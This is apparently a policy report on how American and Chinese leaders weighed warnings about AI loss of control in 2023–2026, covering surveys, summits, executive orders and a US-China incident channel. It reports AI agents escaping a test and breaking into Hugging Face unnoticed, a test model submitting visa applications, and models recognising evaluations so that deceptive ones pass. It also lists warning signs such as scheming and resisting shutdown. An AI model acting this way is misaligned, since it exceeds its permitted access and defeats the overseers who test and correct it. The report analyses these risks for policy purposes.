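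No comparable assessment by the Chinese government appears to be public. The closest is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in September 2025. It lists loss of control among the risks, but it is guidance for developers and doesn't estimate how likely each one is. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own tests of Chinese and Western models, and reported that none had crossed the "red lines" it had set. The European Union has rules instead of a threat assessment. Its code of practice names loss of control as one of four serious risks, and companies that sign it commit to assessing their own models.

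### A survey of national security professionals

The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is the best public evidence of what American officials think when they aren't speaking for an agency. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 percent had worked in the US government, for a median of ten years. IST offered each respondent $150 to answer more than 70 questions about AI in war, cyber security, intelligence and weapons of mass destruction.

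The median respondent expected AI to match human knowledge and intelligence in every field by 2032 and to far exceed them by 2038, though twenty people thought AI would never far exceed them. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, or from "very unlikely" to "likely" on the intelligence agencies' scale.

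Most respondents evidently did not equate AI being outside human control with disaster. Only 26 percent saw at least a one-in-ten chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the risk of extinction below 1 percent. Some may have pictured loss of control as a rogue program that disrupts a bank for a week, and others as something much worse. Sherman Kent found a similar problem in 1951, when people read different probabilities into the phrase "serious possibility." Here the respondents gave numerical probabilities, but the event was vague.

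The survey's results can be reconciled with Gabbard's statement, although they look far more alarming. A 33 percent risk over ten years, if spread evenly, is about 4 percent a year. American intelligence analysts must call that "almost no chance", and their assessment covers mainly the next year. An official could therefore agree with the median respondent and still see little reason to give loss of control more than a sentence.

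In the foreword to IST's survey, its chief executive and a retired general write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they personally find acceptable. IST does not qualify this striking claim enough. The majority was 61 percent of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or about 34 people, less than a third of the full sample. Some of them chose the same range for both, such as 1 to 5 percent, so their risk estimate may have been below their limit.

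The sample also leans towards people who care about AI. IST recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, and 85 percent of respondents dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. Only about 20 had worked for an intelligence agency, although the report describes the respondents as the people who write threat assessments.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, supported the project as a partner. In October 2025 it published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely. A funder with such strong views could influence the choice of survey questions. But the results don't all support its case. 72 percent of respondents named deliberate misuse by adversaries as a top threat, more than any other threat, while 39 percent chose humans gradually handing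 over decisions to AI.

Their views on cooperation were also mixed. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, but when they rated ways to prevent a catastrophe, they had the least faith in international coordination. Many seem to have reached the third step from warning to agreement but doubt that the fifth, finding terms both sides can check and keep, is possible.

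### Why is AI so hard to assess?

Companies hold most of the evidence, and nobody outside a company can see how an unreleased model behaves unless the company gives them access. Several survey respondents complained that the government could not test AI systems independently and had to take developers' claims on trust. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also note that the reports on the summer's incidents varied widely in detail and rigour, which makes it hard to tell whether one company's models are more dangerous or the company was just more candid.

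New models are released faster than anyone can assess them. ODNI's assessment used information available up to 14 March 2026, so it does not cover that summer's incidents. The survey closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI published its account of the first incident, so respondents were not reacting to that account. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. A few months earlier, the survey's median respondent had expected it in 2038.

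The International AI Safety Report found that models were recognising tests more often, which makes the tests less informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader sees a 20 percent chance that a new model would deceive its operators. If a test catches 80 percent of deceptive models and never fails an honest one, a pass should lower the leader's estimate to about 5 percent. But if deceptive models often notice the test and behave well, so that the test catches only 30 percent of them, a pass should lower the estimate only to about 15 percent, even though the leader would see the same result.

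People could lose control of advanced AI without anyone intending it, so intelligence agencies that search for a rival's plans may find no warning. The loss of control might also begin inside an American company, where the law restricts what American agencies may collect. The agencies' methods and mandate both lead them to focus on threats they already know how to report.

Experts disagree about whether reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI. When IST asked, 39 percent of respondents were confident that such signs would appear, and 39 percent were sceptical.

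### Seven warning signs

Intelligence agencies use a method called indications and warning to monitor threats they can't predict. Analysts decide in advance which events would suggest a coming attack, then check whether any have happened. The KGB's list for project RYaN was a poor example of the method.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, drew up a much shorter list for AI in February 2026, after four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers. They proposed seven indicators:

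- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to obey
- manipulating vulnerable users or the system's own operators
- deceiving people by misstating or omitting important facts
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement
- obtaining money, access, computing power or human help without permission
- pursuing the wrong goal competently in situations that training did not cover
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time

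They write that all seven have already appeared somewhere, whether in experiments, academic research or real use. What matters more is where and how often they appear, and the paper grades this on a scale:

| Level | What observers would see |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same indicator |
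| 3 | Repeated incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls and corrections fail, with large-scale harm and few ways to contain it |

A scale like this could help rival governments because it describes what an AI system does, regardless of whose it is. An official in Beijing could use it to grade an incident at a Chinese laboratory without first accepting an American account of China's intentions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also argue that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority.

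The incidents of summer 2026 are hard to place on this scale, however. Some began in controlled tests, which would put them at Level 1. But the models reached real systems, and the later IST survey report describes the models as deceiving people and secretly colluding, which sounds more like Level 4. Two governments using the scale could easily disagree about whether to be alarmed.

Someone also has to act on the warning. Before publishing the list, IST ran two exercises simulating an AI crisis and found that policymakers had little idea what loss of control would involve. Survey respondents later said that governments had no procedure for deciding how to respond to a warning sign.

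### Are the warnings inflated?

The journalist Ken Klippenstein argues in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (2026) that much of the alarm about AI serves the people raising it. He says technologists gain publicity by warning of bioterrorism and machine takeovers, and that treating AI like nuclear weapons makes it seem too important for the public to interfere with. He advises readers to listen to the spy agencies, which in his view see AI as magnifying threats that already exist.

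When a company calls its AI dangerously powerful, it also promotes the product to investors and militaries. It may also welcome strict rules if smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, analyses how AI could affect deterrence, the resources behind national power and a state's understanding of its surroundings. These subjects are important, but they also give governments reasons to become OpenAI's customers. Some of IST's respondents were also suspicious of companies' motives. One wrote that companies would keep manipulating the definitions of human-level AI and superintelligence "to create hype for investment".

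These motives are good reasons to discount what companies say about themselves, but they don't explain all the warnings. Bengio's panel and the AI Security Institute have no models to sell, although the institute relies on companies for access. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that development might outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, which could cost their employers money.

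The spy agencies' lack of alarm is weaker evidence than Klippenstein suggests. They were looking about a year ahead and mostly at foreign threats, so they would probably have written little about loss of control whether or not it was a serious danger. Gabbard did warn about machines acting autonomously, which is more than a larger version of an old threat.

Warnings about China deserve the same suspicion. AI companies can use fear of Chinese progress to argue for contracts and lighter regulation, much as the US Air Force stood to gain from fear of a missile gap. Klippenstein is sceptical of these warnings too. But a leader who is tired of hearing about extinction may dismiss only the warnings about shared danger, and end up with a more distorted view of the threats than before.

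OpenAI's report that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, is harder to dismiss than an executive's speech about the end of humanity. An executive might give the same speech whether or not the danger were real, but Hugging Face could have contradicted the report. The report also led a congressional subcommittee to request a briefing from OpenAI and a group of state attorneys general to instruct the company to preserve its records.

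## How have heads of government responded to warnings about AI?

Only a president can commit the United States to an agreement with a rival, although Congress can question AI companies about incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Since 2023, Rishi Sunak, Joe Biden and Donald Trump have each heard warnings of an AI catastrophe from people who build the technology, and have reacted very differently.

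### Sunak and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 Sunak's government published plans to regulate AI lightly, without a new law. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. Within a week, all three executives had signed the public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In June, on a visit to Washington, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

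He also brought people who shared the concern into government. He chose Ian Hogarth to lead a new £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. Hogarth, an investor, had written in April that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, joined the taskforce's advisory board. Peter Haas expected expert networks to gain influence gradually, but in Britain this took only a few months.

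On 26 October Sunak published the government's analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He said in a speech that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet and that some experts thought it would never happen. He promised not to rush to regulate. Instead he announced a permanent institute for testing new models, which is now called the AI Security Institute.

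The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Sunak invited China over objections from members of his own party. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration set no limits on anyone, so there was nothing to verify. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies that did not include China agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

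Sunak went through the first three steps from warning to agreement in about six months. His choice was easier than an American president's would be, because Britain had little to lose. Its best-known AI company, DeepMind, belonged to Google, and Sunak hoped that Britain would become the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Like Nixon when he gave up biological weapons, Sunak could act on the warning without giving up much and expect some credit for it.

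At later summits, governments spent less time on safety. The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, but France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against "hand-wringing about safety", while President Macron announced about €109 billion of investment in French AI. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris declaration. By then, Sunak had lost an election, and no catastrophe had followed the warnings of 2023. His institute outlasted other leaders' interest in AI safety, and in 2026 its staff were among the first outsiders to test Anthropic's Mythos.

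### What alarmed Biden?

Biden learned about AI partly from seeing it used to imitate him. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could copy a voice from three seconds of speech. At Camp David, Biden also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said the film gave the president plenty more to worry about. Biden had also heard from experts. In May 2023 he dropped in on a White House meeting with AI executives and told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", and in June he met a group of researchers and critics in San Francisco.

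On 30 October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies report on the training and safety tests of very large AI models. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had needed to train at the time. Much of the order dealt with fraud, discrimination and jobs.

Biden took the threat of China leading in AI as seriously as the dangers of the technology itself, and he acted on both. Thirteen days before he signed his executive order setting domestic rules for AI, his administration tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. In his farewell address, he said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI.

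Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes what replaced it: an order of 23 January 2025 telling officials to end Biden's AI measures, and a plan that July saying the United States was in a race for "global dominance" and should remove regulations that slowed its companies down.

### Mythos and the banks

On 20 March 2026 the White House proposed to leave AI companies largely free of regulation. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company released it only to selected partners. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* describes both events and reports that officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. Officials had recently treated Anthropic as an opponent. In February it had refused to let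 the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had labelled it a "supply chain risk".

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reacted fastest. He and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about attacks using Mythos or similar models. According to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), Trump's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, confirmed this on television and said the two men wanted to be sure the bankers knew of the risks. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), which relies on unnamed people, puts the meeting on the day of Anthropic's announcement, while GZERO Media puts it three days later. If the earlier date is right, Bessent had probably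 heard about the model before the public did.

Most public information about the argument that followed comes from anonymous officials. In Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report, one of them called Mythos a "red flashing light" that set off days of round-the-clock calls. Officials who favour more oversight have a reason to describe the alarm vividly, but Bessent's meeting with the banks is good evidence that some of the alarm was real.

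### The order Trump scrapped in May

White House staff spent the following weeks drafting an order on AI and cyber security. Unnamed officials quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* said that Vance and others had suggested using the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's order, and that early drafts would have forced companies to share models with the government before release. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reported that the order contained only "a voluntary framework" by 21 May, when Trump was due to sign it.

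Trump called off the signing that day, while some of the executives he had invited were on their way. Explaining his decision to reporters, he said, "I really thought that could have been a blocker," according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI* (2026) reports that he also said AI was doing "tremendous good" and bringing in jobs, and that he did not want to do anything that would stop the United States from leading China.

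Unnamed officials gave other explanations. The Hindustan Times reported that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, told colleagues that David Sacks had changed the president's mind in a last-minute phone call. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's adviser on AI until March and then co-chaired a White House technology council. The Straits Times also reported the call, though the two accounts may come from the same people. Fortune (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also played a key part in the lobbying. Another possible reason, which some officials mentioned in Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), is that several chief executives could not come to the ceremony.

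The call probably happened and probably mattered, since Trump's public reasons match what Sacks had been arguing. But Trump had held the same view since at least January 2025, so Sacks may only have had to remind him of it.

### What was left in June

Wiles and Bessent persuaded Trump to sign a shorter version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have dangerous enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The Treasury, with other agencies, must set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. One clause states that nothing in the section on new models authorises compulsory licensing.

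The test and the clearinghouse both address misuse in cyberattacks, the danger that Mythos had revealed. The order contains nothing about loss of control. Sanger and Volz pointed out in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that the review also doesn't cover open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

Four days later Trump signed a memorandum telling the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also requires their systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The memorandum's main purpose was speed, however, and some of its restrictions came out of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. It allows the government to drop suppliers who repeatedly act against its policies, which is a way to control companies rather than AI systems. Klare is therefore only partly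 right to see the two documents as a turn towards caution.

Within weeks, the Commerce Department briefly put export controls on Anthropic after a dispute over the safety of Mythos and its consumer version, Fable. Unnamed officials told The Straits Times that Anthropic and OpenAI then treated the voluntary review as compulsory. This partly supports the fear that a voluntary scheme would become a "blocker".

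### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, without OpenAI's researchers noticing. Mythos had alarmed officials because a criminal or a foreign state might misuse it. No criminal or foreign state was directing the OpenAI agents, and the Hindustan Times reported that the episode made officials afraid of models that nobody could control.

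Unnamed officials told the newspaper that Wiles, Bessent and others had been meeting almost daily since the dispute in May to discuss the risks and possible rules. They held regular calls with Sam Altman of OpenAI and with executives at Anthropic. The National Security Agency and the CIA joined some of the evaluations, and health officials attended when the subject was biological weapons. Some participants were learning about AI as they went and had to ask people in the industry how it worked.

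The meetings produced a proposal for an industry-funded regulator, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis of Google promoted the idea and Bessent helped develop it. Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk each told Trump they disliked it, reportedly because it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to it.

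Michael Garcia, who worked on policy at the US government's cyber security agency until June, told Sanger and Volz on the record that "there is a fear of getting ahead of the president". He said he had seen policies change or be dropped after technology executives phoned Trump.

On 10 September a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. He said no, and that his worry was being "put in a very bad position" if the United States failed to win in AI, Sanger and Volz reported. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* reports that he told another reporter how people would stay in control: "We'll always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom."

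Trump repeatedly dismissed warnings about AI over two weeks. On 14 September he wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and told a technology conference by phone that the robots would not take over. A week later he attributed the warnings to "the same people" who had said "We'll all be dead" (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026). On 22 September he told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology rather than restrain it (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026).

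### Why did Bessent worry when Trump did not?

Bessent and Trump may have disagreed less than it seems, because they were talking about different dangers. Bessent's known actions concern cyberattacks on banks, and Trump signed an order about cyberattacks. Trump said he had no concerns when he was asked about extinction. The claim that Bessent also fears an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster than people can follow, comes from one unnamed industry source in the Los Angeles Times. Still, unnamed officials told the Hindustan Times that Trump's aides had had little success convincing him that AI had any significant downsides.

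Their jobs explain part of the difference. If an AI system shut down a large bank, Bessent would have to respond immediately. Sean Cairncross, who sided with him most often, is responsible for the government's cyber security, while Michael Kratsios, who sided with Sacks, is responsible for promoting American technology. This doesn't explain Wiles's position, since her job gives her no special reason to worry about hackers.

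Trump and Bessent also listened to different people. Bessent's staff heard from bankers, testers and security specialists, while Trump took calls from Sacks, Zuckerberg and Huang. Trump's habits seem to fit Yarhi-Milo's finding about personal impressions. Money may also have helped these callers, since AI companies and their executives have given generously to Trump's causes, and some officials looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation. But there were donors on both sides. Altman, who said in September that he might slow OpenAI down, had attended Trump's fundraisers, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million.

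Trump's experience of AI was mostly pleasant. In June 2024 Brockman showed him a program that made videos, and they used it to picture a golf course on the moon, according to The Straits Times. But Trump also asked at that meeting what would happen if a foreign enemy used AI to impersonate him. Biden had also been bothered by fake images of himself. Both presidents quickly understood a harm they could imagine happening to them, but nobody could show Trump a runaway AI system in the same way.

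By 2026, Trump had also made the kind of public commitment that Joshua Rovner described. He had cancelled Biden's reporting rules and promised to win the AI race, so accepting the warnings would have meant admitting that the rules might have been useful.

Sanger and Volz recall that after the September 11 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the government to act on even a 1 percent chance that al-Qaeda would get a nuclear weapon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems follow human intentions, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. Cheney's rule helped make the case for invading Iraq and is not obviously a good one, but it shows that American leaders will sometimes act on a small probability, at least when they have an enemy to act against. Trump's remarks about China follow similar reasoning.

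### The case for Trump's view

Trump agrees with the people who warn him that AI will be enormously powerful. He concludes that whichever country leads in AI will dominate the others, and that an American slowdown would give China control of the technology. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official whom Klare quotes, thinks China may be closer to its own equivalent of Mythos than many in Washington hope.

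On this view, being ahead makes caution possible. Anthropic could hold Mythos back while banks repaired their software, because no Chinese company had a model as good. Trump puts the American lead at about a year, and GZERO Media cites an estimate of seven months. If the shorter figure is right and China kept working, a seven-month pause would use up the whole lead.

Trump and his allies also distrust the people giving the warnings. Vance told reporters that AI companies begging the government to regulate them felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Sacks argued that almost any new rule would help a few large companies and hurt their competitors, and that the law already makes companies liable for the harm their products do. Meanwhile, AI has brought hundreds of billions of dollars of investment into the United States, and nobody knows whether the feared catastrophe is possible.

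Trump does not seem to be following public opinion. In an AP-NORC poll in late September, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling it, according to International Business Times UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). His position was unpopular a few weeks before congressional elections, which suggests he believes it, though his donors' wishes could also explain his stance.

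His argument is a good one against stopping alone. In the hypothetical race described earlier, a leader who badly feared being left behind had to be 91 percent sure that the rival would hold back before doing the same. His argument is much weaker against the review he scrapped in May. A 30-day delay would use up about a seventh of a seven-month lead, or less if testers worked while the company prepared its release.

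A lead over China also doesn't protect against loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were American, and they would have been no easier to stop if Chinese companies had been two years behind. Liability law can deter a company from causing damage it would have to pay for, but not damage so large that it could never pay. Trump's remaining answer is that there will always be a way to switch the system off. The AI Security Institute's tests of whether models could copy themselves to other computers give some reason to doubt that.

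### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, five days after his summit with Xi Jinping, Trump signed an accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the voluntary accord commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had helped to block an outside regulator weeks earlier, accepted outside auditors under the accord. Vance praised it as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Also on 29 September, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their documents.

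On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Trump said its task is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and it reports to him and Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force's other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Bessent and Vance are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

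This should make it easier for a warning to reach the president, since the head of the intelligence agencies now has a direct reason to talk to him about AI. But the director is now also responsible for a policy of staying ahead. The agencies' rules forbid analysts to shape their judgements to suit a policy, so an analyst who thought the race itself was the main danger would have to say so to the director.

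The Force met formally on 15 October, which gave it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the Force discussed no new laws or rules. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon began setting up a reporting system. The first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cyber security, biological dangers and "model control and accountability". Sacks, one of the best-known critics of such warnings, will help to write the report if the job goes to the council he co-chairs.

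Other parts of the government have concentrated on misuse. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to protect America's lead in AI and prosecute foreign states, criminals and companies that abuse it (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

In early December the government received another warning, when AI companies told it of discoveries that could weaken some of the encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that three agencies, including the National Security Agency, said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". According to ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, the National Security Agency's separate advice was that the same discoveries, together with quantum computing, were a "significant threat". Both assessments can be true, because a spy can store encrypted messages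 today and decode them in ten years. But a president who saw only the joint statement would have been much less worried than one who saw only the agency's advice.

On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the accord and agreed on deadlines. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and set minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The June order contained nothing like this, so the summer's incidents had some effect on what the government asked for, though it could not compel companies to comply.

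At a chip factory in Phoenix the next day, Trump said that superintelligence "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that" (RealClearPolitics, *Trump Warns*, 2026). Twelve weeks earlier he had said that he had no concerns. The cautious remark was an aside in a speech about manufacturing, and a few minutes later he told the audience that "whoever wins SI wins".

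## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI, and did shared alarm bring it about?

Two weeks before his speech in Phoenix, Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Washington and Beijing have reached several understandings about AI since November 2023, but none limits what either country may build.

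### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The White House announced that the two governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI, and Beijing announced a government dialogue on AI. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (May 2026), Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed convinced that the two governments needed an emergency channel, "a red phone for AI".

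American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss the shared dangers of AI. People who attended told the newspaper that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and quickly turned to American export controls on advanced chips. Singer (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted. The two governments then published separate accounts in which they complained about each other. The American one mentioned China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese one objected to American "restrictions and suppression".

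Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, shortly after Trump had won the presidential election. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than what the leaders said. Command and control also includes the sensors that detect an attack and the networks that carry orders. Under the Lima wording, a president could still launch nuclear weapons because an AI system had misread a radar signal.

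The statement also required little of either country. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human "in the loop", and there was no sign that China planned to hand the decision to a machine. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, valued the statement mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they didn't seem interested.

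### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder reported for Reuters.

Neither government's main account of the summit mentions AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) covers trade, Taiwan, student exchanges and the Middle East. The White House fact sheet of 17 May lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and renewed access for American beef.

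Two days later, in reply to a reporter's question about AI, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on it and agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo didn't mention a protocol or non-state actors. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) calls the result significant despite the little attention it received. The agreement did restart lapsed talks, but the only thing both governments confirmed was a promise to talk, which Biden and Xi had also made at Woodside.

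### The incident channel

In mid-September Bessent told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). On 20 September, in Manhattan, he proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept the proposal.

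Beijing accepted within days. Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American list, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same items seventh, between drug enforcement and the lease of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo. It describes them as a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents".

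The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Cooperativa's *China y EE.UU. lograron acuerdo sobre carbón y abrieron canal de diálogo* (2026) pointed out that the Chinese text still referred to artificial intelligence. The difference probably doesn't matter for diplomacy, as long as both sides know that the Trump administration uses the new term for all AI. It could matter during an emergency, if an official has to decide quickly whether a misbehaving chatbot counts as an "SI incident".

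Neither list defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. Experts interviewed by VOA, the American government broadcaster, suggested what might count. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, much as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include deliberate attacks using AI as well as accidents, and thought both leaders should quickly be told of anything affecting nuclear command.

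Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own companies report incidents. Washington only began setting up such a system in October, after the Super Intelligence Force met. A government that admits its most advanced model broke into a foreign network also reveals to its rival what the model can do. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend partly on how well both sides protect such information.

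The record of earlier channels isn't encouraging. Beijing suspended a military hotline with Washington in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the two sides made little use of it after they agreed in November 2023 to restore it. Suspending a hotline when relations are bad removes it when misunderstanding is most likely. More recently, defence officials from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

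On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the two governments were still setting up the incident channel.

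### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Xinhua, Xi said that China and the United States should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the remark.

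Bessent described a more specific understanding on CNBC the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he also said, more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

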